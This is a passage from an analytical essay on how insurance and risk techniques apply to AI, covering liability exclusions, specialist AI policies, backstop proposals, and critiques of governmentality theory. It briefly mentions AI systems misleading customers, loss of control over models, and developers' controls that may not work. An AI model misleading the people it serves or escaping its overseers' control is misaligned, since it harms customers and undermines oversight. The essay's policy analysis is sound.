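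Congress responded with the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of November 2002. *Policy watch* (Kunreuther, 2004) describes a programme of up to $100 billion, due to end after three years, under which insurers and the federal government shared losses. Insurers have to offer the cover, but customers don't have to buy it. Under the terms in force since 2020, an insurer pays claims up to 20% of its yearly premiums in the lines of business concerned, and the government pays 80% of the rest. An insurer with $1 billion in such premiums and $700 million in claims would pay the first $200 million and 20% of the remaining $500 million, for a total of $300 million. The government would pay the other $400 million.

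The temporary programme has now lasted 24 years. Both houses of Congress voted this year to extend it by seven years but disagreed about some of its thresholds, according to Rosanes (2026) in *Senate passes TRIA extension as House-Senate differences await resolution*. The House sent a final bill to the president on 8 December, Hemenway (2026) reports in *Extension of Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop Heads to President's Desk*.

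Insurers cover some catastrophic losses even though they have no reliable probabilities for them. An underwriter can limit how much the company could lose. For example, she might add up the value of every building it insures within 500 metres of a stadium and refuse new customers there once the total reaches $200 million. She still has to guess the premium. Ericson and Doyle point out that decisions under such uncertainty can bring an insurer windfall profits as well as catastrophic losses.

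This is good evidence against the view that insurers need a calculable risk. It is weaker evidence against Beck's insurance test, because American insurers returned to the market under a legal duty to offer cover, and the government would pay most of a very large claim. Nobody knows how much cover they would sell without that duty and the government's backing.

### Hurricanes and catastrophe bonds

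Some kinds of loss are too large for insurers even when there are long records of them. Cutler and Zeckhauser call a loss a "catastrophe" if it could ruin one insurer and a "cataclysm" if it would strain the reserves of the whole industry. They arbitrarily set the threshold for a cataclysm at $5 billion. Hurricane Andrew cost insurers $15.5 billion in 1992. An insurer that had studied the previous decades would have been badly prepared, because losses stayed below $7 billion in every year between 1955 and 1988. Cutler and Zeckhauser fitted a statistical model to the records and estimated that hurricanes had about an 8% chance of causing more than $10 billion of damage in a year, compared with about 0.5% for other windstorms.

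Reinsurers can't spread a loss that exhausts them all, so insurers turned to investors. In 1999 Cutler and Zeckhauser pointed out that a $10 billion loss is huge for insurers but small compared with the more than $10 trillion of assets in American capital markets. A catastrophe bond gives an insurer access to some of that money. For example, investors might deposit $200 million for three years and receive a high rate of interest, paid partly by the insurer. If a hurricane of a specified strength hits Florida during that time, the insurer keeps the deposit to pay claims. Otherwise the investors get it back. The insurer knows the money is there, and investors can't lose more than they deposited.

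In *Catastrophe risk*, Bougen (2003) places these arrangements between fears that catastrophes can't be insured and "the extremes of capitalist ingenuity". This seems fair, since Beck was right that insurers could run out of money but paid too little attention to investors who could earn a good return by supplying more.

Investors accept hurricane bonds partly because a storm in Florida rarely affects their other investments. A pandemic does affect them, so *Insurability of pandemic risks* treats the price of pandemic cover as depending on how claims move with the stock market. Investors want a higher return on a bond that loses money just when their shares are falling. The World Bank did issue pandemic bonds, but according to *Securitizing Pandemic Risk Insurance* (2022), critics complained after COVID-19 that the amount had been too small and the money had come too late.

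### The pandemic exclusions

Most business interruption policies, which compensate businesses for lost income, excluded pandemics or paid only after physical damage such as a fire. Schanz and colleagues explain why in a report for the Geneva Association, whose members are the heads of insurance companies and had an interest in showing that they couldn't have paid. They relied on a World Bank forecast that COVID-19 would cost the world more than $4.5 trillion in lost output in 2020. Insurers collected about $30 billion a year in business interruption premiums, so the forecast loss equalled 150 years of those premiums. It was also nearly three times the $1.6 trillion that the world's property and casualty insurers collected each year for all types of cover.

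Schanz and colleagues also objected that much of the loss depended on when governments closed businesses and for how long, which no insurer could predict. If insurers had paid for the closures, governments would have had less reason to keep them short.

The world could afford to insure against pandemic losses if they were spread over time. The industry's experts expected a major pandemic every 30 to 40 years. Over that period, $4.5 trillion in lost output comes to between $110 billion and $150 billion a year, or 7–9% of property and casualty premiums, and businesses would have claimed less than the full amount. But an insurer that began collecting premiums in 2018 would have been bankrupt by 2020. A government can pay first and collect over the next 40 years because it can borrow against future taxes. Cutler and Zeckhauser count this ability to spread losses over time among the advantages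 of government reinsurance.

A state can use that advantage either to rescue businesses after a catastrophe, as many governments did in 2020, or to reinsure private insurers under an agreement made beforehand. A restaurant that expects a free rescue has little reason to pay for insurance. *The possibilities and limits of insurance as governance* (2023) argues that reinsurance is better because it keeps private insurers in the market and can reward businesses that limit their losses.

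Life insurers, by contrast, generally didn't exclude pandemics. They had long records of deaths from disease, and people who buy life insurance tend to be healthier than average. Many insurers also sell annuities, which cost them less when customers die early. Schanz and colleagues cite an estimate by Kirti and Mu that 500,000 extra deaths in the United States would cost American life insurers about $15 billion, or 3% of their capital. More than a million Americans died of COVID-19, but at the same cost per death, even that would have used up less than a tenth of the insurers' capital.

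Insurers could therefore cover deaths from the virus but not losses from the restaurant closures it caused. This supports Dean's argument that calculability depends more on the technique and its purpose than on the danger. It also shows that Beck's test gives a clear result only for a particular kind of loss.

### Losses that leave nobody to pay or to claim

Insurers refuse cover for at least three reasons, which Beck's test does not distinguish. They may lack data, they may lack capital, or the event may destroy the insurer, the customer and the currency the policy would pay out in.

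Governments have done much to make risks insurable when insurers lacked data. The American terrorism programme let insurers sell cover without knowing the probability of an attack, because the government would bear most of an extreme loss. Governments can also help produce data. Biener and colleagues point out that a state can require firms to report computer incidents, which a private insurer cannot do.

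Governments and investors have also dealt with many losses too large for private insurers by spreading them across a bigger group. A fire that destroys a town would ruin an insurer whose customers all lived there, but a national company could pay. If a national company can't, reinsurers in other countries can help, followed by investors and future taxpayers. This works less well the more of the world a disaster damages. Insurance Europe's *Pandemic risk* notes that insurers can cover a limited number of policyholders against a pandemic but can't cover everyone from their own resources.

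Human extinction cannot be insured because it would leave no larger group to share the loss. An insurance payment needs somebody to pay it, somebody to receive it, and goods for the recipient to buy. Extinction would remove all three, so neither better data nor more capital would help. A government guarantee would also be worthless because there would be no taxpayers to fund it.

Beck's test gives the wrong answer for human extinction. An insurer could safely sell a policy that promised a trillion dollars if humanity died out, because nobody would be left to make a claim. It would need no capital to back the policy and could keep every premium as profit. Under the test, the sale would count as a sign that the insurer thought the danger was small, even though the insurer would have no reason to care whether it was.

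The insurer would also have no reason to make extinction less likely, whereas fire insurers gained from prevention because it reduced their claims. A milder form of this problem arises wherever the law caps liability. If a nuclear accident would cost $90 billion and the owners' liability is capped at $16.3 billion, reducing the cost to $50 billion would not change the damages they pay. They would still have other reasons to make the reactor safer, because they want to protect it and have to satisfy a regulator.

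Some disasters short of extinction could still make insurance payouts nearly useless. After a large nuclear war, survivors might have valid policies but no working banks, and they would need grain and clean water more than money. A government could store food in advance, but that would be preparedness, not insurance. If the war destroyed only one country, others could still pay to rebuild it.

Prevention is the only protection against extinction. A government could still calculate expected losses, for instance to tax an activity in proportion to the chance that it kills everyone. The tax might resemble an insurance premium, but it could protect people only by making the activity safer or less common, since nobody would be left to receive a payout.

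## What insurers' treatment of AI shows

Until recently, American insurers covered many losses caused by AI without having decided to. If a company's chatbot libelled someone, the company's ordinary liability policy might pay because nothing in it excluded such claims. Lyons (2026) reports in *Arising Out of AI?* that coverage lawyers call this "silent AI". In 2026 insurers prepared to exclude AI from ordinary policies, while a few specialists sold separate cover for it.

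### Exclusions and specialist policies

In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced three optional clauses on generative AI. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) lists what they remove from general liability policies. The broadest excludes bodily injury, property damage and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes libel, if the harm arises out of generative AI. Its definition of generative AI covers any system that is trained on data and can create content or "responses". If a camera system on a production line passes a batch of defective parts, an example Lyons gives, a court might have to decide whether "pass" is a response.

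Insurers generally need approval from state insurance commissioners to use such clauses. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report from a Washington think tank, cites a finding by the news site The Information that commissioners had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI losses. More than 60 insurance groups had filed such requests. One of them, W.R. Berkley, wanted to exclude claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a defendant could lose its cover merely because a plaintiff alleged that AI was involved.

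Insurers can choose whether to use an approved exclusion. AIG, for example, said it had no current plans to use its own. Jergler warns that nobody will know how widely insurers use these exclusions until existing policies come up for renewal.

The new specialist policies are small. Armilla, which sells cover on behalf of insurers at Lloyd's of London, offers up to $25 million per customer against errors by AI models. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) in San Francisco offers up to $50 million. AXA XL added generative AI to its cyber policies in 2024, but mainly for companies that build or run their own models, so a small firm that uses ChatGPT may not benefit.

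That firm is unlikely to recover much from the developer either. CSIS reports that OpenAI's standard terms limit what it owes a business customer to the fees the customer paid in the previous twelve months, except for claims over intellectual property. A customer that pays $100,000 a year and faces a $5 million injury claim could therefore recover at most 2% of it from OpenAI.

### What AI developers can buy

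OpenAI had secured up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks by October 2025, according to the Financial Times report *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms*. Another person familiar with the policy put the figure much lower, but the newspaper's sources agreed that the cover fell far short of what OpenAI might lose in court.

Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case brought by authors. Semafor reported that the company would pay some of this from its own funds, and EconoFact found it unclear how much. Anthropic later disclosed in its prospectus that insurance had not covered the whole settlement, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026).

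The prospectus, filed on 26 October 2026 for a planned stock-market listing, also warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. Zeballos-Roig (2026), in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*, reports that the company's existing insurance may not provide "sufficient coverage" for a catastrophic incident. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026), the company adds that even the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity or expertise to cover the harm.

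The warning in Anthropic's prospectus fits Beck's argument very well, but companies list every danger they can think of in a prospectus so that investors can't later complain that nobody warned them. Power calls this managing a secondary risk. The warning is therefore weak evidence of how likely a catastrophe is. It is better evidence about the insurance market, because Anthropic knows what cover insurers have offered it.

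Developers can pay for most lawsuits without insurance. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's money on hand at $131 billion, so the copyright settlement equals little more than 1% of it. But when losses exceed what a company can pay, bankruptcy limits what it pays much as a legal cap would. The threat of lawsuits therefore gives Anthropic no more reason to prevent a $4 trillion disaster than a $400 billion one.

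### The Geneva Association's assessment

The Geneva Association (2025), the insurers' think tank, graded generative AI against Berliner's nine criteria for insurability. CSIS reports the result inconsistently. In one passage, generative AI fails three criteria, has trouble with five and passes one. In another, it fails three and has trouble with the other six. CSIS's lists of the three failures also differ, with one including the average loss and the other the frequency of losses.

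According to the Geneva Association's summary, the three main problems in insuring AI are the maximum possible loss, the average loss and the information that customers have and insurers lack. The full report expects losses to be frequent enough in the medium term. It also calls the grading "inherently subjective", so the exact number of lesser problems hardly matters.

The grades partly reflect the size of the maximum loss, which is very large because faulty code written by AI could disrupt services in many places at once. Insurers also struggle to check how a customer uses AI. In the association's survey of 600 companies in six countries, those that had already suffered severe AI failures were among the keenest to buy insurance. An insurer that can't tell which customers are riskiest may therefore attract them. More than 60% of the medium-sized and large firms believed they were already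 covered, but some may find when they renew that they are not.

CSIS illustrates the problem with the average loss by comparing four cases. An airline had to pay 812 Canadian dollars after its chatbot misled a customer, the engineering firm Arup lost $25 million to criminals who had faked a video of its executives, Google faces a $110 million defamation claim, and Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion. CSIS presents all four as cases of a system confidently producing false content, but Arup was the victim of a fraud, and Anthropic's case was about copying books. An insurer would put these cases in different groups, each with a narrower range of losses. Ewald argues that insurers make risks by grouping events, and AI's poor grade partly reflects how little of that grouping anyone has done.

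CSIS also reproduces the association's table of 14 AI dangers and eight kinds of policy, and counts 90 of the 112 combinations as excluded. It treats this as evidence that insurers are retreating. But the association adapted the table from work that the broker Aon published in 2023, before the new exclusions existed, and many of the combinations, such as a patent dispute under an employment policy, were never likely to be covered.

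Two American scholars of insurance law, Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, argued in May 2026 that worries about insuring AI would prove exaggerated or unwarranted. They point out that existing policies already pay some AI claims. This is a good reply to the claim that AI as a whole is uninsurable, but it doesn't address a failure that affects every user of a model at once.

### Regulation by withdrawal

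CSIS argues that insurers have become the most important regulators of AI use in the United States, and that they regulate "by withdrawal". An insurer that sets conditions for cover tells a company how to use AI, while one that excludes AI tells the company only that any loss will be uninsured. CSIS expects many firms to treat an exclusion almost as a legal ban.

In Ewald's terms, an insurer that excludes AI harms from its policies governs by refusing to calculate their risk. Suppose two hospitals use the same model to summarise patients' records. In one, doctors check every summary and a patient comes to harm once in 100,000 cases. In the other, nobody checks and a patient comes to harm once in 1,000. An insurer that priced this risk would charge the second hospital a hundred times as much per patient, whereas one that excluded it would cover neither hospital. An uninsured hospital still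 has good reason to check the summaries, since it pays for its own mistakes. But it has no insurer that has compared hundreds of hospitals and can tell it how much the checking is worth.

But excluding something can be an early step in turning it into a risk. Insurers weren't calculating AI losses before they excluded them. AIUC and others, including researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI, estimated in July 2026 that over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in silent cover that nobody had priced. An exclusion at least separates AI losses from other losses, which an insurer has to do before it can price them. Insurers likewise began excluding computer attacks from general policies in the 2000s, and a separate market for cyber insurance took about twenty years to mature.

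CSIS compares the withdrawal of insurance to a ban, but the comparison holds only where somebody else makes insurance a condition of doing business. Its main example is from 2012, when American and European sanctions cut off tankers carrying Iranian oil from liability insurance, and Iran's exports plummeted. This worked because nearly all major oil ports refused ships without insurance. Few uses of AI face a similar requirement. Business customers do often ask suppliers for proof of insurance, so a small software company may lose contracts without it, but OpenAI and Anthropic have grown enormously with far less cover than they might need.

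Governments can also push insurers towards covering AI. In March 2026 four Chinese government bodies issued 20 guidelines that call for more insurance of AI and other favoured technologies, and a state-controlled insurer already covers some claims over AI-generated content. No one has shown that Chinese insurers have better records of AI losses than American ones. This contrast fits O'Malley's view that politics largely determines where a technique is used.

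### Policies that ask for evidence

Some specialist insurers do make cover depend on conduct. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018. It agrees with the customer on a target, such as a maximum error rate, and pays if the model does worse. The Geneva Association reports that Munich Re's experts examine the model first and use its error rate to set the price.

Suppose a tool makes 100,000 decisions a year and each mistake costs its user $1,000. The expected loss is $2 million at an error rate of 2% and $1 million at 1%. If the premium follows the error rate, the tool's maker can save about $1 million a year by cutting the rate from 2% to 1%. Insurance here works as Ewald described it, and the premium also rewards prevention.

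Other insurers set conditions for getting cover. AIUC requires its customers to obtain a certificate of safety and reliability for their AI agents, backed by outside evaluations every three months. Underwriters at Beazley ask structured questions about how a company governs its AI. Carrier Management (2025) reports that some insurers scrutinise a customer's AI systems before agreeing to provide cover.

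Cyber insurance gives reason for caution. CSIS cites a 2025 study by the legal scholar Daniel Schwarcz and the security researcher Josephine Wolff, who concluded that cyber insurers had largely failed to improve security. The insurers competed on price, asked shallow questions and rarely held clients to their answers. They may also have helped finance the criminals by reimbursing ransoms. In an essay on LawAI, a legal research institute's website, an AIUC employee also asks whether checks on AI will turn into box-ticking. A measured error rate is harder to fake than the answers to an underwriter's questionnaire.

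CSIS wants governments to license independent organisations to verify AI systems, so that insurers can trust what customers tell them. The non-profit Fathom developed this idea and funded the CSIS report. Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, objects that developers would choose and pay their own verifiers, much as banks shopped around for favourable credit ratings before the 2007–08 financial crisis. CSIS replies that the state would license the verifiers, and that an insurer relying on them would still have its own money at stake.

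The best test would be to compare claims from certified companies with claims from similar uncertified ones. If the certified companies had fewer, it would mean that the conditions change more than paperwork, or at least that more careful firms get certified. AIUC's certificate is too new for anyone to know whether they do.

### Charging for losses that nobody can insure

These policies cover at most $50 million, and a developer found liable can pay only as much as it has. Several proposals would make developers take account of larger losses before they happen.

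CSIS suggests a layered federal backstop modeled on the Price-Anderson Act. It cites a version with about $500 million of private cover, an industry pool in the low tens of billions above it, and federal money above that. The private insurers would have reason to inspect developers, and developers to watch each other, because all of them would pay for one company's disaster. If ten developers shared a $20 billion pool equally, each could owe $2 billion for a rival's disaster.

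The weakest point is the top layer, the backstop, where taxpayers would bear the largest losses and developers would pay nothing for creating that risk. Lawyers would also dispute what counted as a single AI catastrophe. The drug company Merck and its insurers spent years disputing whether an exclusion for acts of war applied to about $1.4 billion of damage from a 2017 cyberattack. CSIS would therefore define in advance what triggers the backstop, and delay introducing it until there were loss data to calibrate it.

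Owners of American reactors pay into their shared layer of insurance only after an accident. An AI developer might be bankrupt by then, which is an argument for requiring developers to pay into a fund beforehand. These payments would encourage developers to be careful only if safer ones paid less. A levy on computing power, for instance, would make training more expensive for careful and careless companies alike. It would provide some money for victims but do little to prevent harm.

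Cristian Trout, a researcher on AI insurance, proposed in 2024 that the state become the insurer of last resort. Developers would have to buy cover from it for losses that no private insurer can bear, and the fee would depend on how dangerous experts thought each developer was. Suppose experts estimate that a company has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of causing a $10 trillion loss. Its fee would be $100 million. If it persuaded them that better safeguards had cut the chance to 1 in a million, the fee would fall to $10 million. The fees would help pay for safety research.

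Here an expert's estimate of catastrophic risk would become a technique of government, because the size of the fee would depend on it. The fee, which for extinction itself would really be a tax, is also the plan's weakest point. Trout would survey experts, including the developers themselves, using a scoring method that rewards honest answers. But honest experts can all make the same mistake, and the forecasters in the 2022 tournament disagreed widely about extinction.

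Weil's own proposal, also from 2024, uses the courts. He would let them award punitive damages, meaning damages beyond compensation, when an AI system caused a limited harm that could easily have been a catastrophe. For example, suppose that releasing a model creates a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $1 trillion disaster, an expected loss of $100 million. Suppose also that there is a 1 in 20 chance of a smaller accident with the same cause. For the developer to face the full expected loss, the damages after the smaller accident would have to be

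$100 million / 0.05 = $2 billion.

A developer that expected such a judgment would have reason to fix the cause before release. It might also have to satisfy an insurer, because Weil proposes combining the damages with compulsory liability insurance.

This approach fails if no smaller accident comes before the catastrophe. The court would also have to estimate the chance of a disaster that didn't happen, though it would have a real accident to examine, which Trout's experts might not. The US Supreme Court also said in 2003 that punitive damages should seldom reach ten times the compensation, and $2 billion would be forty times the compensation for an accident that did $50 million of harm. Legislators could reduce this legal difficulty by fixing the damages in a statute, but they would then have to choose the probability themselves.

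Trout's fee does the most to influence a developer before any harm occurs, because the company pays it even if nothing goes wrong. It also requires the most confidence in a number that nobody can check.

### Which losses fit, and what would change that

| AI loss | Fit with the insurance model | Loss data that would move it |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes that harm one customer at a time, such as a misread invoice or a libel | Fits, though cover is still small | Mistakes per million uses and the cost of each claim |
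| A fault in one model that harms thousands of policyholders at once | Small cases fit; the largest fit only with a state behind the insurers | How many customers each fault reached, how long it lasted and what it cost in total |
| Extinction, or a collapse that leaves no working insurers or state | Doesn't fit | None |

Copyright claims are hard to place in this table. Insurers can cover the accidental copying of somebody's picture, and the Chinese policies do. But a developer chooses what to train its models on, so a very large claim over training data may not result from an accident, and insurers have always been reluctant to pay for what customers do on purpose.

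The border between the first two rows isn't fixed. CSIS argues that AI is harder to insure than cyberattacks because a breach at one company doesn't automatically spread to others. Yet it mentions the CrowdStrike outage of 2024, when a faulty update to security software stopped computers at many companies at once. Cyber insurers survived that, so private insurers can evidently bear some failures that hit many customers together. How much more they could bear with AI depends on how often one fault reaches many customers and how much damage it does.

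For the first row, insurers mainly need more claims. If claims are independent, 100 are enough to estimate a rate to within about 20%, and 400 to within about 10%. But if one faulty update caused all 100, the insurer has data on only one event. The records therefore have to include the model, its version and the number of people using it.

CSIS proposes a national incident database to which companies would report ordinary incidents voluntarily and anonymously, as American pilots report near misses. The law would require reports of severe incidents in healthcare and critical infrastructure. Illinois already requires developers of the most capable models to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The voluntary reports would help insurers with failures shared across companies only if they identified the model without naming the company.

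There may never be enough cases of the largest AI failures to calculate how often they occur. An article in AI Frontiers, an online publication, proposes that the US government have insurers estimate the cost of hypothetical AI catastrophes, as it already does for terrorism. The government might ask an insurer what it would owe if a widely used model corrupted hospital records for a month. Like other scenario exercises, this would help a government decide how large a backstop should be, but not what to charge for it.

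## How much the governmentality reading explains

Governmentality writers are good at studying devices such as an insurer's estimate of what a hypothetical AI disaster would cost. They can say who asked for the estimate, what the insurer had to assume and what an official could then do with the figure. It is less clear whether they can explain why governments treat AI as they do, or only redescribe that treatment in their own vocabulary. People in and near the field have argued since the 1990s about how much the approach explains.

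### The case for asking how

Rose, O'Malley and Valverde defended the field in their 2006 review. They present governmentality as a set of questions about who governs whom, by what reasoning, with what devices and to what end. A researcher can answer these by looking at the work of accountants, insurers and psychologists. They deny that governmentality is a general theory of power or society, so in their view it is unfair to criticize it for not explaining capitalism.

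This modesty goes back to Foucault. Valverde (2010), in *Specters of Foucault in Law and Society Scholarship*, argues that Foucault took great care in the 1970s not to offer the European left a new grand theory to replace Marxism. Donzelot and Gordon (2008), in *Governing Liberal Societies*, recall that he never turned his lectures on governmentality into a book.

Defenders also say that the approach reveals alternatives. The criminologist David Garland describes this aim in *‘Governmentality’ and the Problem of Crime* (1999), a later version of his 1997 article. Researchers trace the history of a practice to undermine its "naturalness" and "open up a space for alternative possibilities". For example, a recruiter who sees that a hiring tool has an impact ratio of 0.85 may ask only whether that is high enough. Someone who knows how employers came to use such ratios is more likely to remember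 that a company could also draw lots among qualified applicants, or stop ranking people. But knowing that an alternative exists doesn't show that it would be fairer.

### Programmes on paper

In 1997 O'Malley, Lorna Weir and Clifford Shearing, who worked in the field themselves, criticised researchers for relying on the plans of those who govern and often writing as though the plans had been carried out. They also argued that this research treated opponents mainly as the reason a programme failed, although opponents had often helped to shape the programme.

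GAMIN shows how misleading plans can be. A historian who read only the health ministry's papers might conclude that a computer was directing social workers to families, when nearly all the social workers in Paris were ignoring it. Rodin, in *Studies on governmentality*, cites a similar finding by Clive Barnett and colleagues, who studied campaigns for ethical consumption and argued that they don't necessarily turn people into the self-managing consumers that the theory describes.

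Rodin traces the neglect of conflict to Foucault. When an interviewer asked who was struggling against whom, Foucault answered, "We all fight each other." That answer does little to explain why the French parliament took eighteen years to pass a law on work accidents.

The best reply is that good studies in the field do include conflict. According to Melinda Cooper's introduction to his history, Ewald considered the 1898 law at best a "Pyrrhic victory" for employers, because it let the unions use social insurance for their own ends. Ewald's account stops there, but Cooper continues it. In the late 1920s Communist, Socialist and Catholic unions fought over whether to support a new state scheme. In the 1930s the left-wing Popular Front hoped to create a national insurance fund under workers' control, but its government collapsed in 1938 before it could. The method therefore doesn't require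 researchers to neglect conflict, though some habitually do. But to explain who won, a historian also needs to know about votes, strikes and money.

### Ideal types and actual practice

Garland found the governmentality approach useful for understanding crime control but thought it needed more sociology. Governmentality writers often use ideal types, which simplify a practice to bring out its logic. One example is "actuarial justice", in which courts and prisons sort offenders by risk. An ideal type helps researchers decide what to look for, but it is not evidence of what happens in a particular prison. Garland also thought that writers who concentrated on calculation missed the anger and moral feeling behind much penal policy.

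Suppose two parole boards use the same scoring system, which recommends release or refusal. One board follows the recommendation in 95 cases out of 100. The other follows it in 55, only slightly more often than if it had decided by tossing a coin. Both boards would have the same manual, so a researcher would have to compare the scores with the decisions to learn that the system governs releases at one board and barely affects them at the other.

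This criticism applies strongly to AI, because much of what outsiders know about developers' controls comes from documents the developers wrote. OpenAI's slow response to its own alarm in September 2026 shows why a description of a control is poor evidence that the control works.

Governmentality writers have partly accepted the point. Rose (2000) contrasts sweeping labels such as "risk society" with the view that control practices are changing in a "hesitant, incomplete, fragmentary, contradictory and contested" way. This view is probably more accurate, but it is also harder to disprove, because few facts would conflict with a claim that change is incomplete and contradictory.

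### A vocabulary with no outside

Governmentality writers have a label for every policy, so the labels alone can't explain why a government chose one policy over another. If a government leaves AI safety to developers, they can call it responsibilization, and if it blocks a model, they can call it sovereign command. They can classify a ban as law, an insurance premium as risk, and a restriction based on suspicion as precaution.

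In *Quelle théorie pour l'État social ?*, the French economist Christophe Ramaux makes a similar objection to Ewald. He quotes Ewald's admission that, by a "necessary tautology", a social risk is whatever social security covers. The concept therefore can't explain why social security covers one thing and not another. It can't explain the level of benefits either, since old age would count as a risk whether the pension was 30% or 70% of a worker's former wage. Yet the level was what changed most after 1945, when French governments stopped aiming at a bare minimum and began to protect people's standard of living. Paid holidays fit even less well, because a holiday isn't a misfortune. Ramaux accepts Ewald's history of how the welfare state began, but denies that the ideas that helped create it also explain what it became.

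Rodin offers a plainer explanation than the governmentality reading for one case. Stephen Collier studied a city in southern Russia where reforms of the budget and the heating system failed in the 1990s, and he looked for the explanation in how neoliberalism related to other forms of power. Rodin finds the failure less puzzling, because Soviet engineers had built the heating system for collective use, which made it hard to supply and charge each household separately, and many institutions still worked on socialist principles. A governmentality writer could correctly reply that pipes are a technique of government too, but that reply also shows how easily the vocabulary can be stretched to cover a rival explanation.

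A better reply is that "government" only names a subject, much as "organism" does in biology, and that narrower claims provide the explanations. Ewald, for example, claims that French legislators could not have adopted the principle of professional risk without accident statistics. This would be false if another country had adopted the same principle when nobody had such figures. Such claims explain what made a policy possible, so they need to be combined with an account of why people wanted it, such as Paul's argument that the Commission was building a market. Power's claims about audit are also narrow enough that an organisation's records could refute them.

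### Ewald among the insurers

Ewald's later career also raises doubt about whose interests the analysis serves. He had been a Maoist before he worked with Foucault. After failing to get a post at a leading Paris school of social sciences, he joined the French insurers' federation. According to Cooper, he became close to Claude Bébéar, who founded the insurer AXA, and Denis Kessler, a former vice-chairman of the employers' federation MEDEF. In the early 2000s he advised MEDEF during its campaign to cut back French social protection. His publisher lists him as chair of the scientific committee of the Université de l'Assurance.

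Ewald's writing changed as well. In *Introduction to François Ewald's "The Values of Insurance"*, Behrent (2019) calls an essay Ewald published in 1998 "triumphalist". The essay ends by declaring a society founded on insurance "terribly virtuous". In an interview in 2000, Ewald asked whether social security had come to encourage people to turn ordinary events in life into sicknesses. Insurers call this moral hazard, meaning that insured people may take less care or claim more. *Le risque, nouveau paradigme et analyseur sociétal* (2007) quotes Ewald and Kessler as writing that risk is how we measure "the value of values". Ramaux argues in *Refondation sociale et « risque »* that the notion of risk was part of an ideological offensive by MEDEF.

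Cooper describes the interview as a "180-degree turn" from Ewald's earlier critique of liberalism. Ramaux sees more continuity and asks whether Ewald was already thinking like a liberal in 1986, when he modelled every social problem on the accident. Ewald remarks in the English edition of his history that professing liberalism "would be nothing dishonorable", which gives Ramaux's suggestion some support. But that edition translates a text Ewald revised in 1996, so the remark alone can't show what he thought ten years earlier.

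Scholars have had a similar argument about Foucault's view of neoliberalism. Behrent (2009), in *Liberalism without Humanism*, argued that Foucault had "strategically endorsed" it in the late 1970s. Sawyer and Steinmetz-Jenkins (2019), in *Foucault, Neoliberalism, and Beyond*, describe a 2012 discussion at the University of Chicago between Ewald, the legal scholar Bernard Harcourt and the economist Gary Becker, whose work Foucault had discussed in his lectures. Ewald said that Foucault had made an "apology", or defence, of neoliberalism, while Harcourt wanted to read the lectures as a critique. Becker said that he liked most of what Foucault had written and could not tell whether Foucault disagreed with him. Ilott, in *Generalizing Resistance*, reads the same lectures as an attempt to help scattered political struggles join into larger movements.

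Becker's difficulty is understandable. Foucault described neoliberal reasoning largely in its own terms, and a neoliberal should be able to accept a good description of this kind. The approach therefore has no built-in political direction, although many of its readers have assumed it was radical. A trade unionist can use Ewald's history to argue that injured workers have a right to compensation, and an adviser to employers can use it to argue that this right belonged to an industrial age that has ended.

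Ewald's career can't show whether his history is true. The national accident fund of 1868, for example, attracted few workers regardless of who later employed him. His career does give readers a reason to look for convenient omissions, and the history does have omissions. He says little about the level of benefits, his translator notes that he never mentions the French empire, and Cooper points out that he overlooks the workers whom social insurance left out. But Ramaux found the gap on benefits in the 1986 edition, which Ewald wrote before he worked for insurers, so the job can't have caused it. Cooper considers the value of the history "undiminished".

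### The ordinary view of risk management

Most engineers and regulators would explain risk management without referring to governmentality. In their view, hazards exist whether or not anyone measures them, measurement helps people reduce them, and governments make rules when they learn that something does harm. The history of CFCs supports all three claims, because governments agreed to phase them out once scientists had measured damage that nobody had noticed for decades. A historian who described only how officials came to measure ozone would miss the main reason for the agreement, which was that the ozone layer was thinning.

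An engineer and a governmentality writer usually ask different questions about the same tool, so both can be right about it. The engineer asks whether a hiring tool treats women unfairly and how to correct it, while the governmentality writer asks what the company now has to record, who can compare those records, and which complaints people can no longer enter on the form.

On the ordinary view, legislators would be expected to omit the less serious harms from a law, whereas a governmentality writer would expect them to omit harms that officials can't count, even serious ones. The French law of 1898 left out occupational disease, although lead was already known to poison workers. Parliament began to cover such diseases only in 1919, using tables that matched particular illnesses to particular kinds of work. This fits the governmentality prediction, but a defender of the ordinary view could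 say that legislators were waiting for better evidence.

AI law offers a cleaner test, because researchers can rate the harms before the rules are complete. Suppose they choose 20 harms from hiring tools that a panel considers equally serious. An official could express 10 of them as a rate, but not the other 10, such as humiliating treatment. European standards then set strict requirements for 11 of the 20. If 8 of those 11 were countable, the result would favour the governmentality reading, because a random choice of 11 would include 8 or more countable harms only about 3.5% of the time. If only 6 were countable, the result would favour the ordinary view.

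Existing AI rules differ in whether they cover harms that are hard to count. California defines a catastrophe by deaths and property damage, so a model's slow weakening of people's trust in elections would not qualify. But the European code of practice covers harmful manipulation and loss of control over a model, which are very hard to count.

### What would count against the reading

Several observations would weaken the claim that risk techniques shape how AI is governed:

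- European standards deal with harms that are hard to count as strictly as with equally serious ones that are easy to count.
- The Commission raises its computation threshold, and the developers that no longer exceed it keep testing and reporting exactly as before. The category would then have had little effect on them.
- Developers that face an insurer's conditions, an outside audit or neither use the same safeguards, and differences in their safeguards follow only from their profits and competitors.
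- Governments regularly block models by direct order, without using a threshold, a test or an estimate of risk.
- Legislators regularly act on new harms as soon as victims come forward, before anyone has found a way to measure the harm.

The American order against Anthropic's models and the EU's ban on AI systems that make intimate images are already some evidence for the last two. But there is only one case of each, and the White House had also ordered a test of models' hacking skills. If such cases become common, governmentality writers should not defend their reading by calling the orders "sovereignty" and the bans "law". Those labels might be correct, but they would mean that governments were controlling AI by means other than risk.
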